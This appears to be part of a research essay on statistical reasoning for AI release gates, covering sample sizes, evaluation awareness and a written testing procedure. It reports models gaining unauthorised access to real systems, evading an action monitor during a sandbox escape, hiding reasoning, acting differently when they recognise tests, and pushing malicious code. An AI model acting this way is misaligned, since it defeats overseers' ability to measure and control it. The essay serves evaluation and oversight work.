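When a harm is rarer, finding no instances of it in a fixed number of prompts is weaker evidence against an elevated rate. AdvBench, a widely used public set, has 520 adversarial prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.001 and the acceptable rate is 0.0005, finding no harm in all 520 multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.77. A developer that began with a 1% probability of the elevated rate would end at about 0.77%. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.005, the same result multiplies the odds by about 0.07 and would lower the 1% to about 0.07%.

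Kaur also gives the number of clean prompts that different claims require:

| Claim | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds fall by a factor of ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A model at the elevated rate tests clean by luck less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

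The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. Suites of this size support strong claims about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but only very weak ones about harms that occur once in ten thousand.

The release limit determines how much evidence a developer needs. A developer with a 1% starting estimate and a 1.2% limit needs none. If the starting estimate were 5%, the odds would have to fall to about 0.23 times their starting value to reach 1.2%. By Kaur's formula, this takes about 290 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, about 2,900 if it is 0.1% and about 29,000 if it is 0.01%.

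One harmful output can change the risk estimate more than none would. In the case with 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, one harmful output multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, a larger shift than the 0.77 for none. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, one harmful output lowers those odds, even when the model does not detect the test, because the testers would have expected about five at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable one.

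These figures assume that the prompts are independent trials, but often they aren't. Test writers often write many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1, Kaur's correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 150 independent ones. A human expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run only one trial. The formula also assumes that the scoring rule is fixed. Even a test with no failures sets no bound on harm in ordinary use unless its prompts resemble the ones that users will send.

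Skilled testers can get much more evidence from each trial. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same when the elevated rate is 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one failed campaign at the 10% rate. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula. Estimating them for a real campaign requires a reference model that is known to have the dangerous capability and some idea of how often testers succeed against acceptable models.

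Evaluation awareness can change whether a clean run raises or lowers the risk estimate, as well as by how much, which is why repeated clean runs widen the range in the worked example. Kaur also notes that if a model infers that it is being tested and follows one policy throughout, no number of prompts can reveal more than that policy does.

So a developer with a fixed budget should usually spend the first part of it on models it already knows are dangerous or safe. Suppose it runs the test 20 times on deliberately dangerous models and 10 runs come back clean. The 95% upper limit for the clean rate is then about 70%. Prior-by-prior updating alone could leave rates near 100% in the set, so the developer needs a rule for dropping them, such as this limit, and should choose it beforehand. Once those rates are dropped, a clean result on the new model puts the risk at no more than 0.88% and opens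 the gate, a flag shuts it, and the test is worth at least 0.26. If the developer ran the test only 10 times and five runs came back clean, rates up to 78% would stay in the set, which is slightly too high for the test to improve on the 0.20 from releasing the model untested.

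## Applying the steps to frontier model evaluations

The worked example has one test with invented rates. In a real evaluation round, a developer runs many tests on several versions of a model and usually reports the risk as a word such as "low". A reader can still ask how each result affected the estimate and how the opposite result would have affected it. None of the developers and evaluators discussed below has published a dilation calculation, so sorting their results takes some judgement.

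### Three kinds of result that look alike

A risk estimate can stay wide or get wider for several reasons, and dilation is only one of them. To tell them apart, an evaluator can take each possible test result and divide the rate at which dangerous models produce it by the rate at which safe models do. Observing that result multiplies the odds of danger by this ratio. Each member of the set gives its own ratio, and the reasons differ in where these ratios lie relative to 1.

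| Kind of test | Clean rate, safe models | Clean rate, dangerous models | A clean result multiplies the odds by | A flag multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed direction | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Too easy | 98% | 97% | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| Disputed direction | 80% | 50% to 100% | 0.625 to 1.25 | 0 to 2.5 |

If every figure for a result is above 1, the result raises the risk estimate on every reading, and any widening comes from the whole range moving up. If every figure is close to 1, the test was too easy or too small to move the estimate. A test can dilate the estimate only if it has figures on both sides of 1.

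Evaluators who don't know the rates can ask each other, before the test, what they would conclude from a flag and what they would conclude from a clean result. On any single reading of the test, if a flag would be worrying, a clean result must be at least slightly reassuring. If some of the team would also take a clean result as a sign that the model was hiding something, the team disagrees about which way the result should move the risk estimate.

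### Bad news on every reading

By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

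Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The "increased uncertainty" does not seem to be dilation, because the company would hardly have raised its rating if that search had found nothing. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. That is reassuring, though less so for anyone who doubts Claude's ability to spot such cases, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the scan picked out.

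OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September 2026, seems equally clear. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with reports of more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A developer can decide to hold back a model on results like these without a theory of ranges.

People who agree about what a result means can still disagree more after seeing it. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. One of the questions was whether an evaluator would find dangerous abilities in AI systems.

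Suppose both groups thought such a finding had a 60% chance if a catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The finding would triple both groups' odds of a catastrophe, raising their forecasts to 0.36% and 42.9% and widening the gap between them from 19.9 percentage points to 42.5. If the evaluator found nothing, the odds would halve and the gap would shrink to about 11 points. So a panel's range can more than double even when its members agree on which way a finding should move their forecasts. The project's organisers expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the real gap by only about one point.

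### Tests that can no longer move the estimate

Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards on simulated influence campaigns. The model scored within the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated (scores were near its ceiling) and its targets were simulated people. If most capable models now reach such a score, it barely changes the odds. But a score near the ceiling is at best neutral, so it gives no reason to lower the upper estimate.

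Claude Opus 4.6 presented a similar difficulty. Anthropic had set benchmark scores for automated AI research below which it could readily rule out the need for its next tier of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that it had roughly reached those scores. Because the benchmarks could no longer readily rule out that need, the decision rested mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long tasks and on a survey of employees. Nobody had measured how often such a survey would miss a dangerous model.

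Some tests are too noisy to help. Anthropic plans to retire one that asks models to design DNA fragments that evade screening, because its automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept designs that wouldn't. Expert opinion can also vary widely. Two of the chemists who tried Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a score of zero. Their disagreement widens the range of estimates, but it doesn't mean that any test dilates that range.

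Anthropic also skips some expensive studies on models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This reason makes sense for a test that is too easy or too small, but not for a test whose direction is disputed, because its result might change the assessment a lot.

### Clean results from models that may know

Most disputes about direction in current safety testing come from evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has measured it in some detail. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants inside an AI company, and looked for sabotage of safety research. Another model played the human users and wrote the tools' responses. The scenarios varied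 the aim of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of transcripts, and every flagged case they read was a false alarm. They called this clean result initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They also warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught, which is the worry behind reading B.

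The researchers then counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but they couldn't see its reasoning.

They also asked models directly to tell evaluations from real use. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model told the simulated session from a real one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot, often because the models noticed how sensitive the work was. Souly and colleagues think some of this difference may be unavoidable, since people rarely give models such tasks in ordinary use.

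The model running the test could rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model refused or voiced suspicion, so the measured rate of suspicion depends on whether one counts the last attempt, any attempt or the average. A regulator needs to know which was used, for the same reason that it needs to know about repeated runs. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 also often refused to do the research at all. A refusal is neither sabotage nor a clean performance, so a gate that recognises only those two results cannot classify it.

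The figure was much higher in a later test, in which UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. The institute published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives this and other figures. The tests differ, so the rise from 36.3% to 96% does not establish a trend.

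The same report gives one of the few published figures on how often bad behaviour goes unnoticed. UK AISI told models to break out of a weak simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Excluding the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The absence of an alarm is still evidence against an escape, but weaker evidence than before. If harmless runs pass without an alarm 99% of the time, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds that an escape took place by about 0.45, compared with 0.15 or less for earlier models.

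Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was so aware of being tested that Apollo's tests would yield little evidence about its alignment. In its February 2026 risk report on the model, Anthropic said the model's ability to deceive was not great enough to invalidate the company's evidence. "Little evidence" could mean either that the tests had become too easy or that it was disputed whether their results counted for or against alignment.

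### Whether recognition makes models look better or worse

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task and took a few days, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

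OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use, in situations where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's objective moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the objective had the largest gaps. Counting how often models suspect a test may therefore miss the more important variable, which is what they think it is testing.

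Anthropic and UK AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026), but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons are improved training and awareness of being tested. A clean result from a newer model is good news if training is the reason, but if awareness is the reason, the result may be weak evidence of safety or even a warning.

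Anthropic now tries to measure evaluation awareness from the model's internals rather than from what it writes. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, its investigators found internal signs of awareness linked to a concrete choice. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this makes behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. For a gate, this is the most important gap in the published data, because the rate of awareness doesn't show which side of 1 a result falls on.

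### How much recognition it takes to dilate an estimate

The worked example can show what the missing figures would have to be. Suppose a dangerous model always tests clean when it recognises the test and tests clean half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises the test in a share *w* of runs, its clean rate is 0.5 + 0.5*w*. The developer doesn't know whether recognition has this effect or no effect, so the clean rate lies between 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5*w*. The next table uses three rates from UK AISI's tests.

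| Dangerous models recognise the test in | After a clean result | After a flag | Dilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% of runs | 0.63%–0.73% | 2.05%–2.46% | No |
| 36.3% of runs | 0.63%–0.85% | 1.58%–2.46% | No |
| 96% of runs | 0.63%–1.22% | 0.10%–2.46% | Yes |

Dilation begins when *w* exceeds 60%, and the gate shuts after a clean result when *w* exceeds about 92%. At the two lower rates, the test still works as a safety test should. The rates are only placeholders, because they come from models that nobody has shown to be dangerous and because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

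The table also assumes that safe models behave the same whether or not they recognise the test, setting off false alarms 20% of the time. If they instead also behave perfectly whenever they recognise it, their clean rate is 0.8 + 0.2*w*. This is higher than the dangerous models' rate for any *w* below 100%, so a clean result never raises the risk estimate. With *w* at 96%, a clean result lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.99%, while a flag still raises it to 2.46%.

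Evaluation awareness can therefore dilate an estimate if it may raise dangerous models' clean rate above that of safe models. If it affects both groups alike, it makes the test too easy but doesn't dilate the estimate. An evaluator can check for a difference by running the test with and without a cue, such as peralice's opening line, on models known to be dangerous and models believed to be safe, and comparing how far each group's clean rate rises.

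### Recording recognition as a separate result

UK AISI advises against excusing a flag because the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. The advice follows an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model's reasoning about simulation.

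If a test can only come back flagged or clean, an evaluator who follows this advice and counts a flag as bad news on every member of the set can't also suspect that a clean result is a bad sign. The evaluator can avoid this conflict by dividing clean results according to whether the transcript shows signs that the model recognized the test.

Suppose safe models show such signs in 40% of runs, whatever the outcome, and dangerous models do the same on reading A but show them in every run on reading B.

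| Result | Range after it | Gate with a 1.2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no signs of recognition | 0%–0.63% | Open |
| Clean, with signs of recognition | 0.63%–3.06% | Shut |
| Flag | 0%–2.46% | Shut |

The test no longer dilates the estimate, because a clean result without signs is evidence of lower risk under every interpretation. Releasing the model only after that result is worth at least 0.27, compared with 0.20 for releasing it whatever the test shows. The gate's decision after each result matches this plan, so the developer doesn't face a reversal.

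This depends on models showing that they recognise the test. If models on reading B always hide that recognition, a clean result with no signs of it puts the risk at up to 2.06%, and the gate shuts again. UK AISI's December findings make such concealment more plausible. Recent models solved harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and were better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. Evidence from inside the model, like Anthropic's, doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it needs checking on models that the evaluator already knows to be aware or unaware of the test.

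### How gates treat an unclear result

At current gates, developers usually respond to an unclear result by adding safeguards. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It treats the model as having crossed the threshold, and applies classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and protection against theft. OpenAI similarly treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

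Such a clause gives the developer a third option besides releasing and holding. In the worked example, suppose safeguards reduce the benefit of releasing a safe model from 1.2 to 1.0 and the loss from a dangerous one from 98.8 to 49. Release with safeguards is then worth 1.0 − 50*p*, so the limit on *p* is 2%. After a clean result, the upper estimate is 1.25%, and the developer can release the model with safeguards. After a flag, the upper estimate is 2.46%, which is still too high. The range is as wide as before, but fewer decisions depend on its upper end.

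Anthropic sometimes goes further and applies a precaution without waiting for a verdict. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold for replacing rare experts in developing novel weapons, but gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Mythos 5. It also committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on a difficult judgement about their research ability. A test can't reverse precautions like these, because they don't depend on its result.

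A threshold can be hard to apply even when it contains a number. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress due to AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the company's decision not to treat the next model as having crossed the threshold. A rule that used METR's upper estimate would support this objection, but one that used the central estimate would not. The dispute is over which part of the range counts, and a developer can settle that in writing before anyone makes the estimate.

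The safety margin in the European Union's code of practice doesn't solve the problem either. In the worked example, the estimate before testing is 0.2 points below the limit. A clean result raises the upper estimate by 0.25 points, and a flag raises it by 1.46. A margin large enough to allow for either result would block release before the test, so the developer would be consistent but would never release the model, as when it enlarges its set. A margin is better suited to what the set leaves out. If the developer has already listed reading B, adding a margin for evaluation awareness counts the same doubt twice.

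In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its argument about rivals changes the value of holding, so the decision is not a plan reversal, in which the payoffs stay the same, though it may look like one. If holding were worth −0.5 in the worked example, the limit would rise from 1.2% to 1.7%. The gate would then open after a clean result and shut after a flag, even though the evidence about the model had not changed. Critics can reasonably ask whether the new value is right, or whether it suits the company, but neither question is about how the company updates on test results.

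### A written procedure for one gate over two rounds

The procedure below uses the numbers from the worked example. It checks the test before evaluating the new model, for the reasons already given about order.

Before any testing, the developer writes down and dates:

1. **The hazard and the limit.** The limit is 1.2%, and it applies to the upper estimate. The record includes the value of holding and the events that would justify changing it.
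2. **The starting estimate and its source.** The 1% can't come from the test whose reliability is in doubt.
3. **The set, row by row.** Each row gives a probability of danger, a clean rate for safe models and a clean rate for dangerous ones. Here the last of these runs from 50% to 100%.
4. **Every result the test could give.** The list includes refusals, crashes, tampering and clean runs with signs of recognition. It also states how many runs count and whether anyone may wind back a conversation.
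5. **The updating rule.** The developer updates prior by prior, and after the first round drops clean rates above the 95% upper limit that the data allow.
6. **The range and the decision after each result.** If the estimate starts under the limit and every result would put it over, the test stays out of the gate until somebody improves it.
7. **The outside reviewer and their access.** The reviewer receives the set before the results exist. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR disclosed that they had worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A reviewer on those terms can check the reasoning but not the number of runs.

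In the first round, the developer runs the test 20 times, independently, on models that it has deliberately made dangerous. If at most 11 runs come back clean, the 95% upper limit for the clean rate is at most about 74%, and the test qualifies. If 12 or more do, the limit is at least 78%, the test doesn't qualify, and the developer looks for a better test or applies the gate to the starting estimate. A test that dangerous models pass half of the time has about a 75% chance of qualifying, and one that they pass 80% of the time has about a 1% chance.

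In the second round, the developer runs the qualified test once on the new model:

| Result | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.63%–0.93% | Release |
| Flag | 1.29%–2.46% | Hold, with no second run |
| Any other listed result | The range recorded for it | The decision recorded for it |
| A result not on the list | None until reviewers revise the set | Hold |

The developer and the reviewer should treat any of these as a sign that the gate is failing:

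- Someone adds a reading to the set, drops one or moves the limit after seeing the result.
- The new model recognises the test far more often than the models in the first round did, so the clean rate measured on them may no longer apply.
- Estimates fall after nearly every test over many models. On a correct set, results should sometimes raise them, so a long run of good news suggests that somebody is choosing which results to report.
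- Staff explain flags away as simulation, crashes or grader errors more often than they question clean results.
- Monitored use turns up behaviour that the tests missed. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour only in later monitored use inside the company, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out. Such a finding starts a new round with a new written set, and the earlier clean result doesn't cancel it.
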